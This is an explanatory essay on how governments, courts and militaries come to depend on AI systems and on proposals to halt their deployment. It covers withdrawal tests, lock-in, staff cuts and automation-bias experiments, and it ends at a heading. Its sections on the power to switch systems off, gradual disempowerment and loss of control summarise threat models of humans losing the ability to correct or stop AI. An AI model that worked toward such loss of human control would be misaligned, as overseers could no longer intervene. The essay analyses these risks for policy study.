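# Dependence of institutional decision-making on AI systems and the case for halting their deployment

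## What does it mean for an institution to depend on AI, and how far has it gone?

Governments, courts, armed forces, hospitals and firms now make many decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Software ranks benefit claims by their likelihood of fraud, reads scans, sorts job applications and drafts the letters that tell people the outcome. Some of these systems are statistical models that turn a case file into a score, a decades-old technique. Others are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. An institution depends on AI when it could no longer make its decisions acceptably without such a system.

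Critics of this dependence worry that officials sign decisions they cannot check, and that an institution that discovers a fault in its system may be unable to stop using it. Some of them want governments to halt the deployment of AI in consequential decisions, at least temporarily. Opponents of a halt answer that it would lose real benefits, and that withdrawing a system people already need also does harm. The strength of both arguments depends partly on how much institutions rely on AI, which is harder to find out than how much they use it.

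### Use, reliance and dependence

In decision support, an AI system scores, ranks, drafts or recommends, and a person formally decides. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without a person deciding the case, as when a bank's software blocks a card payment. The distinction shows whether a person formally made the decision, but it is a poor guide to who shaped the outcome, since a clerk who approves two hundred recommendations in an afternoon still formally makes each decision.

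An institution relies on a system when it uses the system's output as an input to a decision, whether or not it could manage without the system. It depends on the system when it could not make its decisions acceptably, in the time it has, without the system. A tax office may rely on a translation tool every day without depending on it. Reliance usually becomes dependence through embedding, in which managers rebuild workflows, staffing, data, contracts and rules around the system until the old way of working no longer exists. Embedding raises the exit cost, which is the money and time needed to stop using the system and the worse decisions that result. A fallback, meaning a tested way of making the same decisions without the system, lowers the exit cost.

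In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the British digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) describes a society-wide version of this process, which he calls "reliance capture". A technology gains so many users that avoiding it becomes difficult. More use yields more data, and the prospect of better performance from that data attracts more users, until people cannot refuse what companies first offered as a convenience. He draws the idea from the private sector and presents it as a warning to the public sector. The idea explains dependence on a popular product better than it explains one hospital's dependence on a scheduling model that no other hospital has.

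### The withdrawal test

We can distinguish reliance from dependence by asking which decisions would stop, get worse or slow down if the system disappeared tomorrow, and for how long. The three cases below use invented numbers.

Suppose a court's clerks use a language model to draft routine orders, which a judge reads and signs. Without the model, the clerks would go back to templates, and orders would come out some days late until they caught up. The loss might be even smaller if the clerks had been checking every draft carefully. Mackenzie-Gray Scott discusses this as the "verification-value paradox", in which the work of verifying an AI system's output takes up the time the system saved. This court relies on the model but does not depend on it. It could become dependent without any change to the software. If it cut half its clerks because of the time saved, losing the model would leave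 litigants waiting until new clerks were hired and trained.

An agency can depend on a fraud score even if its work would continue without it. For example, a benefits agency might receive 10,000 claims a week, 2% of them fraudulent, and have enough investigators to open 300 files. A model's scores determine which 300 they open, though a person decides each case. One in five of those files turns out to be fraudulent, so the investigators catch 60 frauds. Without the score, they would still open 300 files, but they would catch only about six frauds if they picked at random. An old rule of thumb that finds fraud in one file out of twenty would catch 15, provided anyone remembered it. No backlog or alarm would reveal the missed frauds, because they would be in files that nobody opened.

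The same calculation can also show that the agency does not depend on the score. If the score does no better than the rule of thumb, the agency loses nothing by dropping it, however central it looks on the organisation chart. To find out, the agency has to learn how it would perform without the score, which it can do only by opening some files selected another way.

The hardest case is a system that works faster than people can check. Suppose a tool ranks alerts for an air-defence unit, or scans for an emergency department, at 600 items an hour, and five people review its output. Each item gets thirty seconds of one person's attention, which invites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or to miss what it fails to flag. If a careful look takes five minutes, the five reviewers could get through only 60 items an hour without the tool, and the other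 540 would wait too long for a decision to be useful. Matching the tool's pace would take fifty reviewers. An organisation becomes dependent on such a tool when it accepts a pace that its staff cannot match, though a military unit may have little choice, since an adversary helps to set the pace.

The word "acceptably" in the definition requires a judgement that measurement cannot settle. Before the agency bought its score, it caught perhaps 15 frauds a week and nobody called that a collapse, but a return to 15 would look like one to ministers used to 60. "Tomorrow" is also deliberately harsh. With a year's notice, the agency could hire investigators, dig out the old rules and run them alongside the score, which would make the withdrawal far less disruptive. Any estimate of the disruption therefore has to assume a notice period, and a proposal to take AI out of some field is incomplete unless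 it specifies one.

Dependence on technology is ordinary. Modern institutions would also fail this test for electricity, email and payroll software, and nobody wants a moratorium on those. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, identifies a relevant difference between AI and ordinary software. When a database returns something odd, staff can work back through the query to find the cause. They may find it much harder to explain why an AI system advised them to refuse a claimant or open an investigation, or to get the same advice twice. Losing such a system therefore differs from losing payroll software, whose rules the staff still know, because an agency may never have known what rule its fraud score applied.

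### The power to switch off

None of this removes anyone's legal powers. A minister can still order the fraud score switched off, and a technician can do it within hours. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. On their analysis, the idea that people can always switch a system off assumes that someone spots the danger in time, traces it to components within reach, and interrupts it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last of those assumptions, since an air-defence commander who turns off the ranking will have 540 unexamined alerts an hour.

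Sienicki and Sienicki write the practical capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: whether people can localise the process, observe what it is doing, find someone with effective authority to act, and isolate the relevant parts, how far important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback exists. They don't specify the function's form or support it with data, so it serves as a checklist rather than a finding. They grant that switching off a model running on known machines is often a good safeguard, and that fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions can make an interruption less disruptive. They also connect dependence to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its functions, without any sudden takeover. They argue that a formal right to reverse a delegation is not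 enough in that case, because people must also be able to reverse it in practice.

The preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The agency that can order its score off, but cannot then find fraud, can still set goals but has lost much of its ability to achieve them. On this account, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. Control also exists at different levels. An agency may have lost control of fraud detection while the parliament above it can still fund a fallback, which is a reason to hesitate before describing a dependent institution as captured.

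### Halting deployment, halting development

Deployment means using a system in real decisions, while development covers the training and testing that come before. A pause in training would stop companies from building more capable models but leave existing fraud scores and triage tools in use. Under a halt to deployment, agencies would stop using these products, though laboratories could go on training new models. People who fear future models have reason to want a pause in training, but it has no obvious use for someone whose complaint is about how a benefits office uses AI now.

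A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, with a stated period or a condition for ending it, while a ban has neither. Siân Berry, a Green member of the British parliament, writes in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's paper that she wants the most dangerous uses banned, including live facial recognition. A moratorium on the same technology would have to state when, or on what evidence, the police could resume using it. Legislatures have already tried several moratoriums of this kind. The effect of a halt also depends heavily on whether it covers existing deployments or only new ones. A freeze on new systems doesn't disrupt a dependent institution, but it leaves the dependence in place. An order to stop using installed systems carries out the withdrawal test in practice.

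### How far use has gone

The available figures measure how much institutions use AI, not how much they depend on it. Even when a figure is high, the institutions it covers may be able to stop using AI tomorrow.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems as of February 2026. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%. These figures are the broadest measure of AI use, but they don't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from a caseworker who cannot clear the day's files without one.

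United States federal agencies must publish inventories of what they do with AI, which provide something closer to a census of institutional use. Brookings found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the reported uses in each of the three years. In 2025, agencies with more than 15,000 employees averaged 211 uses each, mid-sized agencies averaged 48, and those with fewer than 1,000 employees averaged five.

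Many of the uses concern back-office work, but the Department of Justice listed 170 that support law enforcement, more than half of its inventory, and the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 in health and medical services. The Social Security Administration listed only 17 for service delivery and benefits processing. These counts do not show which agency depends most on AI, because one system on which pension payments waited would matter more than a hundred that summarise memos. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or had not yet reached deployment, so agencies were unlikely to depend on them yet. Outside contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems whose origin agencies disclosed, so in most of those cases the agency does not hold all of the relevant expertise itself.

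One category in the inventories is meant to identify important uses. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to give details of uses that affected rights or safety and that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration replaced this with "high-impact" uses, those that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Agencies flagged 351 uses under the old wording in 2024 (16.5% of the total) and 445 under the new wording in 2025 (12.3%). Of the flagged uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 85% kept the designation, but agencies downgraded 32, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

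That reason may well be true, but an agency can depend on a tool that falls outside the official category. A triage tool is rarely the principal basis for an arrest or a refusal, because an investigator makes that decision later on other evidence, but the tool determines which threats the investigator sees. The fraud score in the earlier example could avoid the "high-impact" label for the same reason, yet if the agency withdrew it and nobody could recall the old rule, the agency would miss nine-tenths of the frauds it now catches. Outsiders also learn less than they should about the uses that agencies do label high-impact, because more than 85% of those deployed lacked some of the information on risk mitigation that the White House budget office requires.

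The best-known measure for the United Kingdom is the value of public AI contracts. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that this value grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025, and that there are now more than 1,500 contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. These figures measure what the state has bought rather than how much it depends on AI. A department may pay for licences its staff don't use, or come to need a tool that came free with its office software. Surveys of firms are similarly ambiguous, since a company that says it uses AI may mean that an intern uses a chatbot or that it cannot lend without an AI credit model.

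The use of AI in courts and armed forces is harder to track. The American inventories cover only the executive branch, which excludes courts, and agencies report only what they can share publicly, which presumably leaves out much that is military or secret. The inventories also omit the AI efforts of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that the Trump administration set up in 2025. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the Defense Department used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The department had access to Claude through a contract with the data company Palantir, and later began removing it. The reporting is evidence that AI had a part in the operation, but judging dependence would also require knowing whether the operation could have gone ahead without it.

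### Albania's AI minister

Formal delegation has gone furthest in Albania, though a formal title doesn't show how much decision-making has actually been handed over. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to an AI system called Diella, the first time any government had done so. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he presented it as overseeing all public procurement contracts, immune to bribes and intimidation, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

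Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Diella began as a chatbot, which Albania's information-technology agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government later gave it ministerial rank. On the e-Albania portal, where Albanians handle most of their dealings with the state, the chatbot directed people to the right service, while the portal's existing software continued to produce the documents. If the chatbot were withdrawn, citizens would have to search the menus themselves, but they would still receive their documents.

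If Diella's ministerial title carries real authority, it should be in procurement, but the announcement went well beyond any documented transfer of decisions. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes the procurement role as something Rama stated publicly after naming the minister. The government planned to hand over procurement tasks gradually, and the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Applying the withdrawal test would require knowing which tenders officials could no longer award without Diella, which can't be inferred from its rank or the government's promise. An obscure fraud score may influence more of a state's decisions than an AI system with a minister's title. By September 2026, Rama was describing Diella's purpose more generally, telling the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public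 services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

The actress Anila Bisha, who lent Diella's avatar her face and voice, sued the government for €1 million, arguing that she had agreed to play a virtual assistant on e-Albania, not a minister. The administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). A suspension would have shown which tenders, if any, stopped without Diella.

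In a January 2026 interview quoted by Ta Nea, Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. The people who configure it may still be open to favours and threats. A year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation against the agency doesn't establish that anyone tampered with Diella's output. But the agency also designed the workflows and scripts that guide Diella's answers, so a state that let Diella judge bids would be trusting the agency's staff and the foreign companies whose model Diella runs on.

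## Why do AI systems become hard to remove once they are in use?

Institutions usually become dependent on an AI system gradually, without deciding to. They accept a cheap trial and rearrange their work around a tool that seems useful. Then they cut staff, shorten deadlines and sign contracts on the assumption that the tool will stay. Managers may have good reasons for each decision, but together these decisions make the system harder to remove, and the early ones are much easier to undo than the later ones.

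### A dollar a year

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, agreed with OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT for a year at one dollar per agency. Anthropic offered its Claude model at the same price within days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal*, and Google later charged 47 cents for Gemini. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under these offers, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people.

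Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, explained the one-dollar offer in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* by saying that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. A trial is the cheapest way to learn whether a tool works, but at one dollar nobody has to justify the expense. An agency can give the tool to every employee without saying which work it should improve, and by the time it has to pay the full price, staff have built habits around the tool.

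The price has begun to rise. OpenAI's dollar offer ended on 30 September 2026, and agencies now pay for what they use, at half the standard rate, under terms that run to the end of 2028. Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. An agency that pays the higher price does not necessarily depend on the tool, since it may find it worth the money. Leaving is still easy at this stage. OpenAI's new terms include no platform fee and no spending commitment, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. An agency could keep leaving easy by doing part of the work without the tool during the trial, and by deciding beforehand what result would justify the full price.

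### Workflows and data

If the institution keeps the tool after its trial, staff begin to redesign their work around it. They write templates for it, connect it to other software, and change the application form to collect the model's inputs, perhaps dropping the free-text box that caseworkers used to read. They may also retire older systems. A NASA procurement official told FedScoop that the agency had been using AI to reduce the number of its contract-writing systems and expected to go from three to one within a year. Retiring systems saves money, but it leaves staff without them to fall back on if the AI tool is removed.

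An AI system also changes an institution's data, though less visibly. The benefits agency in the earlier example opens the 300 files a week that its fraud score ranks highest. After two years, nearly everything it knows about fraud comes from files that the score selected. Anyone who wants to write a new rule, or sell the agency a better score, has to learn from those files, which contain little about the frauds the score misses. The agency could keep a source of knowledge independent of the score by choosing 15 of each week's 300 files at random instead of by score. It would miss fewer than three of the 60 frauds it now detects each week, and after a year it would have 780 files chosen without the score to learn from. Keeping written copies of the old rules, and storing records in a format that other software can read, would make the score even easier to remove.

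### The office that kept twenty caseworkers

The difficulty of removing an AI system probably rises most when managers cut or reassign the people who used to do the work. Suppose an office employs 100 caseworkers, each of whom decides 1,000 cases a year. It automates most decisions and keeps 20 caseworkers. If the office then has to withdraw the system, those 20 can decide only 20,000 cases a year, leaving 80,000 undecided. If hiring and training 80 replacements takes nine months, the backlog reaches 60,000 cases.

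The new caseworkers do not clear that backlog. With 100 staff, the office can again decide 100,000 cases a year, which only matches the number of new cases. To clear the 60,000 old cases within a year, it would need another 60 caseworkers, whom it would not need afterwards. If its 100 staff each decided 10% more cases instead, they would clear the backlog in six years.

The backlog equals the number of missing caseworkers, times 1,000, times the years it takes to replace them. If the office had kept 40 people instead of 20, the backlog would be a quarter smaller, at 45,000 cases, provided the extra 20 kept deciding real cases and didn't lose their skills. Their salaries would use up a quarter of what the office saved on staff. Halving the training time would halve the backlog. With nine months' notice, the office could avoid the backlog by hiring and training people while the software still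 ran.

These numbers are invented. The backlog would be 7,500 cases larger if the remaining 20 spent half their time training newcomers. It would instead be smaller, nearer 30,000, if the newcomers became productive at an even rate over the nine months rather than all on the last day.

Some officials expect to cut staff. The chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, said that efficiency gains from AI would probably let his agency reduce the number of people supporting its mission, and that he would do so. FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts* also reports that the federal workforce has had a net loss of nearly 265,000 workers since January 2025. AI does not explain that loss, which came during a political drive to shrink the government, and the federal chief information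 officer said in December that he had not yet seen AI displace anyone outright.

Staff cuts make an AI system harder to remove, largely regardless of why the cuts were made. An information-technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An office that loses its staff and then brings in AI to cover the gap has no fallback from the day the system starts.

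### Training for work that may disappear

The nine months in the example depend on having people to hire and a course to train them on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how both could disappear early, through what they call "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect machines to take over a task, employers have less reason to train staff for it and individuals less reason to learn it. They put their money and effort elsewhere, often into AI. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely and more necessary.

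The expectation that AI will do a job can reduce the supply of trained workers before any system works, and even if none ever does. Imagine that the local college closes its course for caseworkers because students have stopped applying. If the office now needs eighteen months to train replacements, withdrawing the software would create a backlog of 120,000 cases, twice as many as before, even though the software hasn't changed. An employer could counter this by paying for a fixed number of training places each year, whatever it expected of the technology.

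Kulveit and colleagues propose that employees who expect to lose their jobs to AI stop learning their trade, but they do not measure this effect. That expectation is easy to find. FedScoop reports that an official at the National Weather Service told a public panel that it would be irresponsible to claim nobody would lose their job, and that the change was coming "whether we like it or not". The remark does not show whether employees who hear it stop learning their trade.

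### Deadlines at machine speed

When AI speeds up decisions, people come to expect that speed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), describes the result as self-reinforcing dependence, in which an organisation needs more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace. The argument is based on incentives, and the paper gives no example of an organisation where this has happened, but it could plausibly happen.

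Suppose a legislature sees how quickly the automated office works and cuts the legal deadline for a decision from eight weeks to two days. More people apply because decisions come quickly, and the caseload grows from 100,000 to 150,000 a year. If the office then withdraws the system, its 20 caseworkers would leave 130,000 cases a year undecided. Even with all 100 of its old staff back, the office would fall behind by 50,000 cases a year and miss nearly every deadline. It would need more staff than it ever had, or a change in the law. The legislature could have made withdrawal easier by including in the two-day rule a provision that the eight-week deadline would return whenever the system was out of service.

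### Approvals and contracts

Purchasing rules may make it harder for an office to replace its AI supplier. American agencies rely on a federal programme called FedRAMP to check the security of cloud services. Suppliers that have passed can sell at once, but others may have to wait, however good their products are. The fewer suppliers that have passed, the harder it is for an agency to switch. The government's current terms with both OpenAI and Google cover FedRAMP-authorised products, so an agency leaving one of them has at least one approved alternative.

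Contracts can narrow the choice further. In *Outsourced & Automated*, a report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Fergusson (2023) identified 621 AI contracts with state and local governments. Agencies had signed most of them without competitive bidding. Many vendors used cooperative purchasing, in which one state signs a contract with a company and dozens of others buy through it without running their own procurement. This spares a small agency months of paperwork, but the agency never compares suppliers and so never learns what a replacement would look like. Fergusson adds that state agencies struggle to hire people with AI expertise and rely on the vendor's word instead. An agency in that position may have no one who can write the specification for a new system.

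The same dependence can make it harder for the state to regulate AI companies. In *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, Bhardwaj warns that these companies become harder to challenge as governments build their products into public services. This is his opinion, but buyers face the same bargaining problem with any sole supplier. Agencies have more leverage if they keep a second supplier ready, sign contracts that require the return of their data, and avoid terms that renew automatically.

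### When competitors adopt too

A bank that can approve a loan in minutes takes customers from one that needs a week. If every bank uses an AI credit model, the first to give it up loses business, even if it has kept its old loan officers or another fallback. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to grow as AI improves, until companies that insist on strict human oversight can no longer compete. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a state that removed AI from its military would endanger its own security.

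Both claims assume that the AI does the job well. A bank whose model approves bad loans gains by dropping it, and competition then speeds the removal. Competitive pressure also varies across institutions. Claimants can't switch to a rival benefits office, and courts rarely compete for cases, so competition explains little about dependence on AI in much of the public sector. Where institutions do compete, a rule that binds all of them at once reduces what each loses by removing its AI. A financial regulator can impose such a rule on banks, but rival armies have no common authority that could do so.

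### Increasing returns and path dependence

Adoption by others can also tie an institution to a particular product, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. The more drivers choose one side, the better that side becomes for everyone else. At first the proportions fluctuate, but once one side gets far enough ahead, all drivers move to it. Something as minor as a dog running into the road on the first day might determine which side that is. Arthur uses the term "increasing returns to adoption" when a technology's payoff grows as more people adopt it. The outcome then depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the choices, which economists call path dependence.

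In his model, technologies A and B compete for adopters whose old equipment wears out one at a time, in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter of the first type receives

a + r × n(A) from A, and b + r × n(B) from B,

where a is larger than b, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and r is the benefit that each earlier adoption adds. This adopter abandons A once B's lead exceeds (a − b)/r. The other type behaves in the same way with the preferences reversed.

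Suppose each adopter initially values its favourite technology at 10 and the alternative at 8, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. An adopter will then give up its favourite once the other technology leads by more than 20 adoptions. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to choose either technology, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. Eventually one technology will, by chance, reach a lead of 21. From then on, all new adopters choose the leader whichever technology they initially favoured, so its lead only grows and the market is locked in. If adoption instead made a technology less valuable, for instance by driving up the price of its inputs, the two would continue to share the market.

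The technology that wins may not be the better one. Intervening later also takes a larger subsidy, because the leader's advantage grows. A subsidy just above 0.1 persuades those who originally preferred B to choose it again when A leads by 21, but it has to exceed 8 when A leads by 100. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in, because people who foresee that a technology will win have a reason to choose it now.

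In this invented market, a supplier that gave its product to the first 21 offices would capture the whole market. Arthur's model doesn't quite cover the one-dollar licences, though, because he assumes that the technologies are open to everyone and that nobody sets prices strategically. He notes that proprietary methods break this assumption. A company that can choose its price has, if anything, more reason to buy an early lead. It is less certain that AI products have strong increasing returns. Shared training materials and trained staff suggest that they do, as does the data that additional users supply in Mackenzie-Gray Scott's account of reliance capture.

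Arthur's lock-in also differs from dependence as defined here, because all agencies might settle on the same chatbot while each could still manage without one. Lock-in does harm only if a better alternative was available, and a product's early lead alone is not enough reason to assume one was.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if an AI system is easy to remove at first, the harm it does may not show while removal is still easy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

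Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at small cost.

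The caseworker office faces the dilemma on a small scale. It could drop the software at no cost in the first month, but it would learn of wrongful refusals only when appeals were decided, perhaps a year later. If it had dismissed 80 people by then, it would no longer have the staff to act on what it learned. Collingridge would advise postponing the dismissals until the first appeals were decided, which would cost the office a year of 80 salaries.

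Croy objects that if nobody can predict a new technology's effects, as Collingridge claims, the office cannot tell whether the ability to turn back is worth a year of salaries. Without some prediction, it has to allow that the mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy concludes that decision-makers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, rather than require every option to be easy to correct. The objection is weaker for an office that automates familiar work. Such an office has years of records on how often its own caseworkers made errors and what those errors cost, so it can estimate the stakes much better than anyone could for the car in 1908.

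History is also evidence against the strictest form of the dilemma. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, usually after a delay. For example, they cleaned up car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. That delay was tolerable because the chemistry of exhaust was well understood and the damage was neither sudden nor irreversible. Control has proved harder where the risk depends on how people and politics respond to a technology, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. A language model that staff use for everything from letters to legal advice fits that description. A fraud score is probably easier to control because it has one task and its errors can be counted.

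### Tools that come and go

Many AI tools never get far along this sequence. Many of those in the federal inventories had not got past the pilot stage. The figure of 3.4 million people counts everyone with access to discounted tools, whether or not they use them, and a GSA official acknowledged to FedScoop that some offers "may not have taken flight so much". Staff cuts can also slow adoption. Congress's auditors found that the IRS was losing the people it needed to benefit from AI.

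Institutions can also drop a tool they have adopted widely. The Department of Health and Human Services gave its entire staff access to Claude in December 2025 under the one-dollar deal. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products a few months later, the department told staff it was disabling the tool, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The department had probably not reorganized much of its work around Claude in so short a time. The order gave some agencies six months to phase the products out, which suggests officials expected removal to be harder at those agencies.

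An office that loses one language model can often substitute another, particularly for drafting and summarising, where a person can judge the new model's output by reading it. Replacing a fraud score takes longer, because the agency has to test the new one against its own cases. Either way, the agency can change suppliers without giving up AI. If the caseworker office could change models in a week, it would delay about 1,500 cases. If a halt covered every model, the office would have nothing to switch to and would face the full backlog of 60,000.

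## Do people still decide when an AI system advises them?

Institutions that use AI in consequential decisions usually leave the formal decision to a person. Officials often present that person as the safeguard, who can overrule the system when it is wrong. Experiments only partly support this idea. People follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, and they are often wrong when they overrule a system.

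### Following, missing and rejecting

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses what the system did not flag. In the benefits agency from the earlier examples, an investigator makes an error of commission by refusing an honest claimant because of a high fraud score, even though the claimant's payslips explain everything. A second reviewer of the 300 opened files might catch that refusal, but would never see a forged claim that scored too low to be opened.

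Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the system is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Over-reliance can also be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot missile units whose established practice was to default to the automated settings. Failures in the missiles' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths.

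The same official can make both mistakes. In selective adherence, people follow advice that fits what they already believe, such as a stereotype about a group, and discount advice that doesn't. An official's overall rate of agreement with the advice can look reasonable despite this pattern. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites American studies in which judges had discretion to correct a risk tool's biases but often used it to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In those studies, introducing the scores widened racial gaps in detention before trial.

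### Time and blame

Agreeing with a system is usually quicker than disagreeing with it. Suppose a clerk has to handle 200 recommendations in a four-hour afternoon. Approving one takes a minute, and rejecting one takes five minutes longer because the clerk has to read the file and write down a reason. The clerk then has time to reject only eight, even if the system is wrong about forty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an article on how people respond to erroneous algorithmic scores, cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance.

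Fear of blame can have the same effect. An official who wrongly overrules a system has to defend a personal choice, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the recommendation. If wrongly overruling costs the official O and wrongly agreeing costs A, then overruling is the safer choice only when the official believes the chance that the system is wrong is greater than

O / (O + A).

If wrongly overriding a recommendation and wrongly approving one bring equal blame, a cautious official will override only when he thinks the recommendation is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as a wrong approval, this threshold rises to 80%, and he will approve a recommendation that he thinks is 75% likely to be wrong.

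Fear of blame can also lead people to overrule the system. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face far more criticism than one who detains a harmless person. That could explain why, as Green reports, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants. Holding people responsible also doesn't necessarily make them defer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites a finding that social accountability reduces automation bias. An agency that holds its officials equally responsible for both mistakes would bring the threshold back to 50%.

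### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, judging by features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

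Among people who knew least about AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little familiarity makes people overconfident about a technology before they learn its limits. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which may be sensible because they could see less of the aircraft. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was sometimes the right decision, and the figures measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

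To measure errors directly, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public sample 9.0% of the time. These percentages understate the effect of bad advice because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

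Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. They say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it includes 1,592 rounds from the public sample, and the experiment produced only about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice for that sample, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it.

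The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more credible, but their training may not be the cause. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways that a survey doesn't measure. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission.

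### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

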